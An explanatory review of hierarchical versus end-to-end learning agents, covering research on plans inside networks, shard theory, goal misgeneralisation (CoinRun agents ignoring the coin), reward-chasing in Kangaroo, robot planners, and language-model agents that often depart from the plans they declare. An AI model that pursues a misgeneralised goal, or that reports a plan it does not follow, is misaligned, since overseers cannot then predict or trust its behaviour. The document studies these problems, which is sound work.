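The effects of the random edits varied a lot, so those columns are rough. But the probe's edits did better than the random ones in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan. Even in the best layer, the box edits failed in about a fifth of levels, so an engineer who changed the plan could not be sure the agent would follow it.

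Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network and in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### How the network chooses between routes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how another DRC network builds its plan, and they read the plan without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of a path. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some channels represent moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others represent later moves.

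The network extends each path a square or so at a time, using the same learned weights everywhere on the board. Obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it so that another route can replace it. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the network settled on one within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

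This competition is a gate that nobody designed. The network can also postpone moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the second box's move in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then transfers it to a short-term one.

To find out how much the plan matters, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly wiped what the path channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and wiping 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent. Editing the channels for box and agent movement changed the agent's next move as intended 88.1 per cent of the time. To test their account further, they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. The agent, which had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, then solved a 40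 by 40 level.

The researchers describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered, and they could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They examined this one network closely, then found the same mechanisms in four others after labeling the channels with a simpler automatic method. The analysis was also easier because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. A network that steers a warehouse robot from camera images might not contain a map that is so easy to read.

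Even a readable plan doesn't fully reveal the goal. The strength of the network's path channels doesn't reflect the length of a route, even though training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that path finishes growing first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which some alignment researchers consider a risk in its own right.

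### Subgoals in a network that predicts actions

A Sokoban plan is a list of pushes and steps, not a set of reusable options. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, searched sequence models, the kind of network behind language models, for something closer to options. They trained the models to predict what expert agents would do next, using recordings of the experts visiting coloured places in a set order, either in a grid world or as a simulated four-legged ant. The recordings contained no rewards or labels for the experts' goals.

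In the grid world, a probe could tell from the model's activations which place the expert was heading for, and became more certain as the expert went on. The researchers then trained a small controller for each subgoal. It is a matrix U that changes the activations e partway through the network:

e ← e + Ue

Applying these controllers in the right order made the models complete longer sequences of places, in orders that did not appear in training. Each model had therefore learned "go to blue" as a reusable behaviour, although it predicted one action at a time.

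This first version needed labels for the subgoals. The second version added a *metacontroller*, a separate network that learns which controllers to apply and when to change them. It represents each controller by a code z, which it updates at every step:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

Here z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code and βₜ is a gate between 0 and 1. At 0 the old controller continues, and at 1 the new one replaces it, much as an option stops when its termination function equals 1. Values in between blend the two. In the trained system, β stayed close to 0 and jumped to about 1 when the expert began heading to its next place, although nothing in the training penalised frequent switching. If β had stayed at 0.5 instead, the original code would have had a weight of 0.125 after three steps, and an observer would have had trouble naming the current subgoal.

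The gate learned this only when the sequence model was frozen. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both together, the gate usually switched once at the start and never again, a form of option collapse. Because this training aimed to predict actions, training for reward can't be the only cause of collapse.

They then compared ways of learning a harder task, in which the agent earned a reward only after correctly visiting a whole sequence of places. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the sequence model directly, using a version of GRPO. About one in a million of the model's random attempts succeeded, so it had almost nothing to learn from. In *internal reinforcement learning*, the sequence model and the gate stayed fixed, and a new policy learned which code to choose each time the gate opened. This method reached a high success rate, while the others failed to learn within a million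 episodes.

In one of the systems that failed, the gate had opened at every step since it was first trained on the recordings. This system also started with a fairly high success rate, but it didn't improve. With so many choices in each run, it is hard to learn which ones led to the reward. By contrast, Liu and Jing had found that stopping every option after one step made almost no difference to option-critic. A likely reason for the different results is that option-critic learns its stopping rule from reward while everything else is changing, whereas this system's gate learned from the recordings and then stayed fixed.

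The experiment only partly supports end-to-end training. The subgoals formed without labels, but the experts' behaviour already consisted of trips to coloured places, and the researchers added the gate themselves. While learning from the recordings, the metacontroller also had access to the later part of each one. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their method's large advantage over others was measured in a controlled setting, and they have not yet tried it on larger models and tasks.

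### Shards as unplanned gates

*Shard theory*, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of human values, makes a broader claim about what training produces. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, that form through reinforcement. For example, if a person meets a friend and feels rewarded when the friend smiles, the thoughts that led to the meeting grow stronger and return in similar situations.

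Supporters apply the same idea to artificial agents. An end-to-end warehouse robot might acquire one shard that pulls it towards the shelves when an order arrives and another that pulls it towards the dock when its battery is low. The situation would act as a gate by activating one shard or the other. Unlike options, several shards can be active at once and pull towards different plans.

Shard theory is a plausible picture of a trained network, but it's hard to use for prediction. It has no precise definition of a shard, no procedure for finding one in a network, and no rule for how competing shards combine into an action.

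Maze-solving networks offer a small test. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies networks from an earlier project, which had trained fifteen of them to find a piece of cheese. The study concentrates on the fifth, which was trained with the cheese always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Training therefore rewarded both heading for the cheese and heading for the top right, since they led to nearly the same place. If someone moves the cheese elsewhere, they lead to different places.

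Turner later cited the study as evidence that real networks develop several shards, each active in certain situations. The set-up fits that reading, but it also fits an agent with one fixed goal that gives some value to both the cheese and the corner. Such an agent would go to whichever was worth the effort of reaching, so its behaviour would also depend on the maze. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations, so evidence for shards has to come from finding separate influences inside the network.

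### When two goals coincide in training

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation has the same cause. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, agents would miss it and still run competently to the end of the level.

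Reading the agent's plans during training might not have revealed the problem. In every training level, the same route led to the coin and the end wall, so a map of arrows like the one from Sokoban would have looked right whichever goal the agent had.

The 2021 experiments showed that agents made this error less often if the coin had sometimes appeared somewhere other than the end of the level in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result, then found that spreading the training coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) kept the coin at the end in training and reports that its agent, ACE, still learned to pursue the coin. ACE continued to learn in the new levels, but without any information about reward there. The paper also cautions that a small improvement in score may come only from avoiding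 monsters and lava.

### Would a competent agent settle on one goal?

Critics of shard theory argue that a bundle of influences is only a stage, and that competent agents will tend towards one coherent goal. One argument is that the more varied the training tasks are, the fewer accidental cues coincide with the reward every time, so training should remove influences that follow such cues. The CoinRun results support this, since modestly varying the coin's position was enough to remove the agent's habit of running to the end.

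Another argument is that a shard able to plan ahead could keep the agent away from situations that activate competing shards, as a person who wants to be healthy might avoid walking past a sweet shop. The competing shards would then receive no more reinforcement. Suppose the agent follows each of two shards with a probability proportional to e raised to that shard's score. If the scores start equal, the agent follows each shard half the time. If one score then rises by 3 and the other doesn't change, the probability of following the lower-scoring shard falls to 1/(1 + e³), or about 5 per cent.

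Turner accepts that many shard-based minds would end up optimising a single utility function, a scale on which the agent ranks outcomes. He considers this claim fairly mild, because the agent makes the scale for itself. So the two sides agree more than they seem to about where such agents may end up. An engineer would still need to know how far her robot had got in this process and which influences were coming to dominate its behaviour.

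### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If competence made agents more coherent, one might expect more capable models to fail in more consistent ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving language models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

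For example, suppose three robots should each take a crate to bench A, and there are four benches. Write each delivery as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the bench the robot chose and 0 for the rest. The error is the squared distance between this list and the correct one, so a wrong bench scores 1² + 1² = 2 and the right bench scores 0. Averaged over many deliveries, the results are:

| Benches chosen | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
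|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 25%, C 25% | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| A 90%, B 5%, C 5% | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.185 | 0.925 |

In the second row, the average list is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), which gives a bias² of 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how often it makes them. The last robot has the highest incoherence, yet it is right nine times in ten and is easier to forecast than the second robot.

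Hägele and colleagues mostly used a different distance, suited to probabilities, but found similar patterns with squared error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and safety questions. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. Across these tests, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

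Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this. The researchers therefore also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, though about as accurate, and software repairs with more actions showed the same pattern. Yet a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign of a model's inconsistency rather than the cause of it.

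Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, as if they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

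These results are evidence against the idea that greater capability automatically brings coherence, but they don't show that models have many goals. A shard-driven agent could behave the same way every time it met the same situation. An agent that always ran past the coin to the wall would have an error-incoherence of 0, and so would an agent with a single wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced models fail at complex tasks, they are likely to fail inconsistently instead of pursuing some stable goal. Their tests only partly support this, because exam questions give a model little opportunity to pursue another goal. They also say the training objective in their tasks had no serious fault, and worry that with a badly specified objective, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve.

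Inconsistent errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones. With o4-mini, averaging several answers cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. A robot can average several proposed routes before it moves, but it can't use this method on actions it can't undo, such as a delivery.

Repeated runs also make inconsistent errors easy to detect. If an engineer sent the third robot out thirty times, she would probably see it choose a wrong bench. She would not detect the error of the robot that had learned to head for the north wall in thirty runs unless she also moved the crates or found its goal in its network.

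## What do direct comparisons in games, robots and driving show?

An engineer who has to choose between a layered robot and an end-to-end one could train both and compare them. But if the layered robot starts with a designer's FETCH and CARRY and the other starts from nothing, a win for the layered robot may only show that the designer knew something useful. A fair comparison holds four things equal:

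- *Training data*: both agents learn from the same amount of experience, including whatever went into training the sub-policies.
- *Prior knowledge*: the end-to-end agent also gets, in some usable form, what the designer wrote into the subgoals, rules and pseudo-rewards.
- *Compute*: the agents have networks of similar size and do similar amounts of processing, both in training and in use.
- *Exploration*: both agents come across equally useful situations while they learn.

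Few studies equalise all four. Prior knowledge is the hardest to equalise, because designers often build a hierarchy to supply it.

### When the advantage is exploration

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated why hierarchical agents had done better on simulated robots. They gave the four-legged ant four tasks: walking round a U-shaped corridor, pushing a block aside to reach a target, and pushing a small block to a target with and without a maze. Hierarchical agents such as HIRO did well, while end-to-end agents made almost no progress in ten million steps.

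The hierarchy might make learning easier, since "go two metres east" is simpler to evaluate than a set of joint forces. Or it might only help the agent explore, since an agent that pursues one target for ten steps travels further than one that changes direction at every step.

To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained an end-to-end "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It took 70 per cent of its training examples from its own experience and 30 per cent from HIRO's. It also learned from multi-step rewards, which add the rewards from several steps to an estimate of the rewards that follow. The shadow agent did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. An end-to-end agent with multi-step rewards but without HIRO's experience still made almost no progress, so the shadow agent's success depended on that experience.

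They then tried to produce good experience without a hierarchy. One method alternated at random between a policy trained on the task and a policy trained to reach random places. Another trained five policies on the task and switched among them at random. Each method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks, and both usually did better if they used one policy for several steps before switching.

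Most of the hierarchy's advantage on these tasks therefore came from exploration. Some division into modules still helped. Both replacement methods and HIRO did worse when their separate policy networks were merged into one network with several outputs. The study covers only a few designs and one simulated body, and it doesn't test whether a hierarchy makes skills easier to transfer to new tasks.

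If a hierarchy is useful mainly for the experience it produces, an engineer can use the hierarchy to train an agent and then remove it. The finished agent may perform just as well, but it will have no labelled subgoals for an observer to read.

### Climbing or punching in Kangaroo

Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) used a hierarchy in this way in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*. One of their test games was Atari's Kangaroo, in which the player is supposed to climb ladders to reach a joey but can also earn points by punching enemies. Ordinary agents tend to stay in a corner and punch.

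Their method has several steps:

1. Experts choose a set of options, such as climbing and dealing with enemies. Each option trains separately in a modified version of the game with its own reward.
2. A manager follows written rules to choose an option. In Donkey Kong, for example, it chooses to climb when nothing is nearby and to jump when a barrel is close.
3. A neural policy learns alongside the manager, and a gate blends their choices.
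4. The researchers remove the rules, the options and the gate, and train the neural policy further on the ordinary game.

The blend is

π = β_L π_L + β_N π_N

where π_L gives the manager's action probabilities, π_N gives the neural policy's, and the gate's weights β_L and β_N add up to 1. If the manager gives "up" a probability of 0.9, the neural policy gives it 0.1, and the manager's weight is 0.75, the agent goes up with probability 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

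This procedure suits PPO, an algorithm that learns from its own current behaviour. For DQN, a form of deep Q-learning, and its relative C51, Ye and colleagues instead recorded the manager playing the game and trained the networks on the recordings. They then counted how often each agent reached the higher floors in 30 runs, and measured average scores separately:

| Agent | Reached floor 2 | Reached floor 4 | Average score |
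|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 0% | 14,592 |
| DQN | 0% | 0% | 14,822 |
| C51 | 0% | 0% | 13,854 |
| Rules and options alone | 100% | 30% | 2,238 |
| PPO blended with rules and options | 100% | 50% | 5,351 |
| DQN after pretraining | 100% | 100% | 114,665 |
| C51 after pretraining | 100% | 100% | 8,193 |

The C51 results show most clearly that a higher score doesn't always mean more progress toward the intended goal. After pretraining, C51 reached the fourth floor in every run, yet it scored much less than ordinary C51, which never left the first floor. The PPO scores follow a similar pattern. Without the rules and options, the pretrained neural policy scored only 2,754, although Ye and colleagues don't report how often it reached each floor.

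Like the shadow agent, the DQN was a plain network that did well when trained on a hierarchy's experience. The DQN far outperformed that hierarchy.

Further training on the ordinary game raised the pretrained PPO policy's score to 131,842. This score suggests that the agent had found something better than punching enemies in a corner, but the floor counts don't include it. The omission is important because this stage of training rewards only the score, which had been a misleading reward for ordinary PPO. The final agent is also a plain neural policy, without any of the options.

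Two other agents help show what kept the pretrained ones climbing. PPO with extra information about the objects on the screen scored 14,247, and a hierarchy with a learned neural manager instead of written rules scored 10,601. Neither ever reached the third floor. A hierarchy was therefore not enough to keep the agent climbing when its gate learned from the score.

The comparison gave the hierarchical agent more prior knowledge and training than ordinary PPO. Its climbing option was trained in a version of the game without coconuts and earned 20 points for reaching certain positions, so an expert had in effect told the agent to go up. Ordinary PPO had neither this hint nor the options' separate training. The results show that a hierarchy can pass an expert's knowledge to a neural policy. To test whether it does this better than other methods, Ye and colleagues would have needed to give an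 end-to-end agent the same knowledge, perhaps as a shaped reward.

The expert's knowledge also has to be good. In Seaquest, where the player must shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface for air, pretraining alone left all three algorithms with lower scores than their ordinary versions:

| Algorithm | Ordinary | After pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,247 | 1,802 |
| DQN | 3,259 | 1,966 |
| C51 | 4,381 | 2,774 |

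Further training brought PPO to 4,759, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. Ye and colleagues see no clear gain from pretraining in this game and suspect that their rules or options were not good enough. They also warn that an agent may rigidly follow a bad rule and that later training may struggle to correct this behavior. In Donkey Kong, however, pretraining raised the score from 4,536 for ordinary PPO to 87,780.

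### Separate options for steering and speed

*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) keeps the options in the finished agent, which controls one car on a simulated three-lane highway. The agent loses reward for following too closely, driving at the wrong speed, drifting from the centre of the lane, failing to keep right, and crashing.

The designers wrote all the options by hand. Two change the speed by 2 metres per second, and two move the car into the next lane in about five seconds. One keeps the present speed and position, and an emergency option brakes as hard as is safe. The driver can start an option only if the car is predicted to be safe when the option ends. The option stops when it reaches its target or when the car is no longer predicted to be safe at the end.

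A braking rule defines what is safe:

min(d, d + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b) > d_safe

where d is the gap between two cars, v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leading and following cars, b is the hardest braking either can manage, and d_safe is the smallest acceptable gap. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second follows one at 20, and both can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The follower needs 90 metres to stop and the leader needs 40. A gap of 60 metres would shrink to 10, which is acceptable if d_safe is 5. A gap of 50 would shrink to nothing, so the rule forbids it.

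De Cooman and Suykens compared four learned drivers:

| Driver | Control of speed | Control of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | continuous | continuous |
| Single options | one option at a time, for speed or steering | the same |
| Combined options | an option | an option, at the same time |
| Hybrid options | continuous | an option |

The comparison is fairer than most on safety because the same braking rule also limits the baseline's actions. None of the drivers, including the baseline, crashed in training or evaluation, so the lack of crashes can't be attributed to the hierarchy. The braking rule is the more likely explanation. The result also holds only for a simulator in which the other cars follow fixed rules.

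The hybrid driver earned the highest average reward over ten training runs, and its results varied least between runs. The driver with single options learned most slowly and couldn't change speed while changing lanes. De Cooman and Suykens then tested the best policy of each type in light and heavy traffic. All four performed similarly and did better than a cautious rule-based driver, with the baseline and the hybrid slightly ahead in heavy traffic. Training took 10 to 30 per cent longer with options.

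The clearest difference was in the lane changes. With options, they took about five seconds almost every time, partly because that duration was built into the options. The baseline's lane changes varied widely and were often too abrupt, even though its training included a penalty for jerky control. With options, someone who sees from the log that a lane change has begun can forecast where the car will be and when, unless the safety check cuts the manoeuvre short. The baseline's log shows only the policy's target speed and position at that moment.

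Even in this carefully designed system, an option's label could be misleading. For steering, the emergency option and the option that keeps the car in place normally do the same thing, so the gate normally earned the same reward for either. The trained gates developed a slight preference for the emergency option, so an observer could see "emergency" in the steering log while the car was just staying in its lane. De Cooman and Suykens say that a small penalty for choosing this option would fix the problem.

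They also tried letting the driver interrupt its options, and found that it often abandoned lane changes halfway, so they suggest adding a deliberation cost. Other drivers on a highway also have to predict what the car will do, so an abandoned lane change may do more harm than the car's own reward reflects.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Some recent robots use a language model as the upper level and a *vision-language-action model* as the lower level. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It is itself an end-to-end policy, and can also work without a planner above it.

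*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. If a user asks for a vegetarian sandwich, the planner looks at the table and gives the controller a command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". It writes a new command every second, or immediately if the user says something, so the robot follows a command for more than a second only if the planner repeats it.

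The training data came from people operating the robots by remote control. The researchers divided the recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds. Another model then generated requests that might have led to each skill, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?"

The experiments compared several versions of the system on clearing a table, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries. Each version had 20 trials per task, and the person scoring them didn't know which version was running. The most useful comparison was between the full system and a flat controller, one without a planner, trained on the same invented requests. When asked to clear away only the yellowish things, the flat controller often cleared everything, while the full system followed the request and adjusted to corrections. This comparison holds training data roughly equal but not compute, because the full system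 uses two models that start from the same three-billion-parameter network, while the flat one uses only the controller.

One of the two measures, "instruction accuracy", also favours systems with readable commands. It is the share of the planner's commands that fit both the request and the scene. A flat controller writes no commands, so the scorer had to guess its intention from its movements. The other measure, the share of objects that ended up in the right place, applies equally to both kinds of system, and the full system did better on that too.

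Two versions of Hi Robot kept its controller but replaced its planner. When a human expert wrote the commands, the controller made almost no errors, so most of the failures came from planning. When GPT-4o wrote them, they were often wrong, such as "pick up bermuda triangle" or a command to pick up a new object when the gripper was already full. GPT-4o is a much larger general-purpose model, but it wasn't trained on the robot's data. Hi Robot's own planner had an instruction accuracy more than 40 per cent higher than GPT-4o's on average. An observer could read all of GPT-4o's commands, but they would mostly have shown that the robot was about to make a mistake.

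Shi and colleagues used two separate models, but they suggest that a single model could do both jobs, first writing a command and then carrying it out.

### Planning and acting in Gemini Robotics 1.5

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a robot controller that can write down short steps, such as moving the gripper closer to the clothes, before it moves. The controller made more progress on tasks with several steps when this ability was turned on. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so training data and prior knowledge were too, and only the processing at run time differed. This is good evidence that written subgoals can help a robot act, even without a separate planner.

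The team also say that the written steps let people predict what the robot will do next. In one of their examples, a water bottle slips from a humanoid robot's right hand and lands near its left, and the next written step is to pick it up with the left hand. The company's report gives no count of how often the robot did what it had written, so readers can't check how reliable such predictions are.

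The full system adds a planner, which splits a task into instructions and decides when each one is finished. The team tested it on eight long tasks with two kinds of robot, alternating between systems on the same equipment. The controller alone, set to write out its steps, made at most 44 per cent progress on any task, while the full system often came close to 80 per cent.

Hierarchy may explain only part of this gap. The controller is a smaller model, built mainly to produce movements, and at least three of the eight tasks required a web search, which is one of the planner's tools. A single model with the planner's size, knowledge and tools might have closed part of the gap.

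A second comparison kept the two-level design and the controller but changed the planner. The team sorted the failures on subtasks into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Specialised planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a subtask too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Controller fails to carry out the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

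The specialised planner had extra training in understanding physical scenes. Most of the improvement came from better plans. The controller's failures also fell from 13 to 9 per cent, although the controller hadn't changed. Chance may explain this, or a better planner may give the controller easier instructions and leave objects in easier positions.

Even so, an engineer can learn more from this table than from a single failure rate. It shows that better planning would have prevented more failures than better movements, which she would have to infer from the robot's behaviour if the controller were flat. The results don't support the team's broader conclusion that combining low-level control with high-level reasoning is the critical path to useful robots, because the team didn't test a system of comparable ability that does both with one model.

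### Cars with two planners

According to Fraunhofer's *Hierarchical structures can be the key to safe and efficient AI systems*, the automotive and aviation industries have traditionally built safety-critical systems from modules because modules are easier to maintain and back up, and make the source of a failure easier to find. The article argues that hierarchical reinforcement learning could bring the same advantages to learned systems, but offers no measurements.

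In a modular driving system, separate parts detect other road users, predict their movements and plan a path, while an end-to-end system does all of this with one policy. A car can also run both and use an *arbiter* that selects which plan to follow. How well the combination works depends heavily on the arbiter.

Suppose an end-to-end planner alone would produce 100 dangerous plans per million kilometres, and a modular one 50. An arbiter catches nine in ten of the end-to-end planner's dangerous plans and switches safely to the modular planner each time, but it also switches needlessly for a fifth of the distance. The end-to-end planner then produces 80 dangerous plans, eight of which get through, and the modular planner adds ten during the needless switches. The total of 18 is much lower than either planner's total alone, but more than half of it comes from the needless switches.

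To test such a car fairly, a company would have to run each planner alone and then both together, on the same roads and with the same sensors, because a low crash rate for the whole car can't show which parts are responsible. It would also have to record how often the arbiter switches and whether each switch was necessary. If the company retrained the end-to-end planner with the arbiter running, it would have to repeat the tests, because the planner might adapt to the overrides, as the warehouse robot did by taking the detour.

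## Do language-model agents keep to the subgoals they are given?

A *language-model agent* is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads its *context*, a text that holds the task and everything that has happened so far, and writes the next action, such as a web search or a command. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the context. Many of these agents begin by writing a plan, so anyone can read their subgoals. How well the plan predicts the agent's actions depends on what makes the agent follow it.

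Suppose an agent in the warehouse office has to buy a new wheel for the robot. It plans to find the part number, collect three quotes and order from the cheapest supplier. If the plan is only text in the context, it influences the model, but the model can still place the order after one quote. The program can instead enforce the plan by giving the model one step at a time and adding a gate that blocks any order until three quotes have arrived.

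### Three ways to run the same model

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared three conditions, keeping the model, its tools and its limit on steps the same:

- *No plan*: the model picks one action at a time in response to the latest result, a loop known as ReAct.
- *Declared plan*: the model chooses a planning mode and writes a plan, which then sits in the context of the same loop.
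- *Routed plan*: the model chooses a planning mode, and a fixed router passes the task to an executor built for that mode.

The router is an ordinary lookup that runs once per task and never learns, unlike the routers inside neural networks. It has four executors:

| Mode | What the executor does |
|---|---|
| Predefined | writes a full plan and follows it without changes |
| Sequential | carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the rest |
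| Hierarchical | splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers |
| Search | writes several plans, carries out each one, and keeps the run that a judge model rates best |

The tests used three models from 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) and four sets of tasks: doing chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), using websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified).

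To find out whether agents followed their declared plans, a checking program matched the steps of each plan to the agent's actions. A run kept its structure if every step that the program could check happened in the planned order, with other actions allowed in between. The ranges below cover the three models:

| Tasks | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of more than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
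| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 5–33% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three sets, which leaves out Gemma's 12 per cent on SWE-bench.

Longer plans offer more chances to miss a step, so the share of plans followed in full will inevitably fall as plans get longer. If an agent kept to each step with a probability of 0.85, it would complete a five-step plan in order 44 per cent of the time and a nine-step plan 23 per cent of the time. On ALFWorld, the agents kept the structure of plans with eight to ten steps in at most about 1 per cent of runs. Few plans were this long, and the checker is rough. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the annotators agreed with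 each other only slightly better, at 0.35. An agent may also have good reason to depart from a plan, such as when a step turns out to be unnecessary. Even so, an observer who expected the agent to follow a long plan in order would usually have been wrong.

### How much enforcement helped

These are the shares of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 solved:

| Tasks | No plan | Declared plan | Model chooses the mode, router enforces it | Best single mode, enforced |
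|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (Search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (Search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (Hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (Search) |

Writing a plan hardly helped by itself. The paper's headline gains, about 44 percentage points on ALFWorld and 8 on SWE-bench, are those of the best enforced mode over a declared plan. Oota and colleagues identified that mode by running all four modes on every task, so the gains show what the executors can do. An agent that had to choose its own mode gained less.

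Search also had an unfair advantage because it carried out an average of 3.35 plans per task. To allow for this, the researchers ran the agent without a plan three times and let the same judge pick a run. This raised DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld from 44.0 to only 52.6 per cent. Even if the judge had picked a successful run whenever there was one, the figure would have been 60.0 per cent, so extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain there. On SWE-bench, three runs without a plan reached 41.0 per cent, close to the hierarchical executor's 44.2 per cent. The results therefore support enforcement strongly on ALFWorld but only weakly on SWE-bench.

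The models were poor at choosing a mode. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and task set, they did worse when choosing a mode for each task than when using the best single mode throughout. The exception was Gemma on WebArena, which succeeded on 43.2 per cent of tasks with its own choices and 37.8 per cent with the best single mode. Shuffling each model's choices among the tasks, while keeping how often it used each mode, changed success by no more than chance would explain. Each model favoured certain modes, but there was no reliable sign that it matched them to the task.

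Letting DeepSeek reason before choosing a mode lowered its success rate on ALFWorld from 72 to 66 per cent. Adding examples of tasks paired with suitable modes then raised it to 81 per cent. But even a perfect choice might not help much, because choosing the best mode for each task in hindsight would have solved 95.3 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, while Search solved 97.8 per cent at least once in three attempts.

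### Order without success

The executors preserve the order of a plan by construction, so Oota and colleagues didn't need the checker for them. As with Parr and Russell's partial programs, an engineer can know before any test that the order will be kept. However, an agent that keeps to the order of a plan may still not reach the goal. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek finished every step of its sequential plans on every task but solved only 63 per cent of the tasks. With hierarchical plans it solved 84 per cent, although it finished the whole plan on only 37 per cent before reaching the step limit. The hierarchical plans had about thirteen steps and the sequential ones about four, so the longer plans probably contained steps the tasks didn't need.

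Reading a plan doesn't help much in predicting success either. A judge model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the task. DeepSeek's declared plans averaged 2.84 and its search plans 2.53, although the search plans succeeded almost twice as often. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's score and success was never stronger than 0.18.

In the warehouse office, the program can guarantee that three quotes arrive before the order goes out, but not that they are for the right wheel, unless someone has also written a check for that.

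### Good plans and bad clicks

If an agent fails with its own plan, either the plan or the execution could be to blame. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) separated the two by giving agents plans based on experts' annotations. It used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in 38.5 per cent of cases and the task in 36.4 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2 per cent of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3 per cent. Execution was therefore the main bottleneck, at least for these small models from 2025.

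About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32 per cent of its jumps to a web address led to a page that did not exist. When it had to write out each action in full, 34 per cent of its actions were invalid. Choosing from a list of valid actions cut this to 2 per cent, but the model then tended to choose arbitrarily when it was unsure. Other restrictions on an agent's choices also rule out impossible actions without ensuring that the agent picks the right one.

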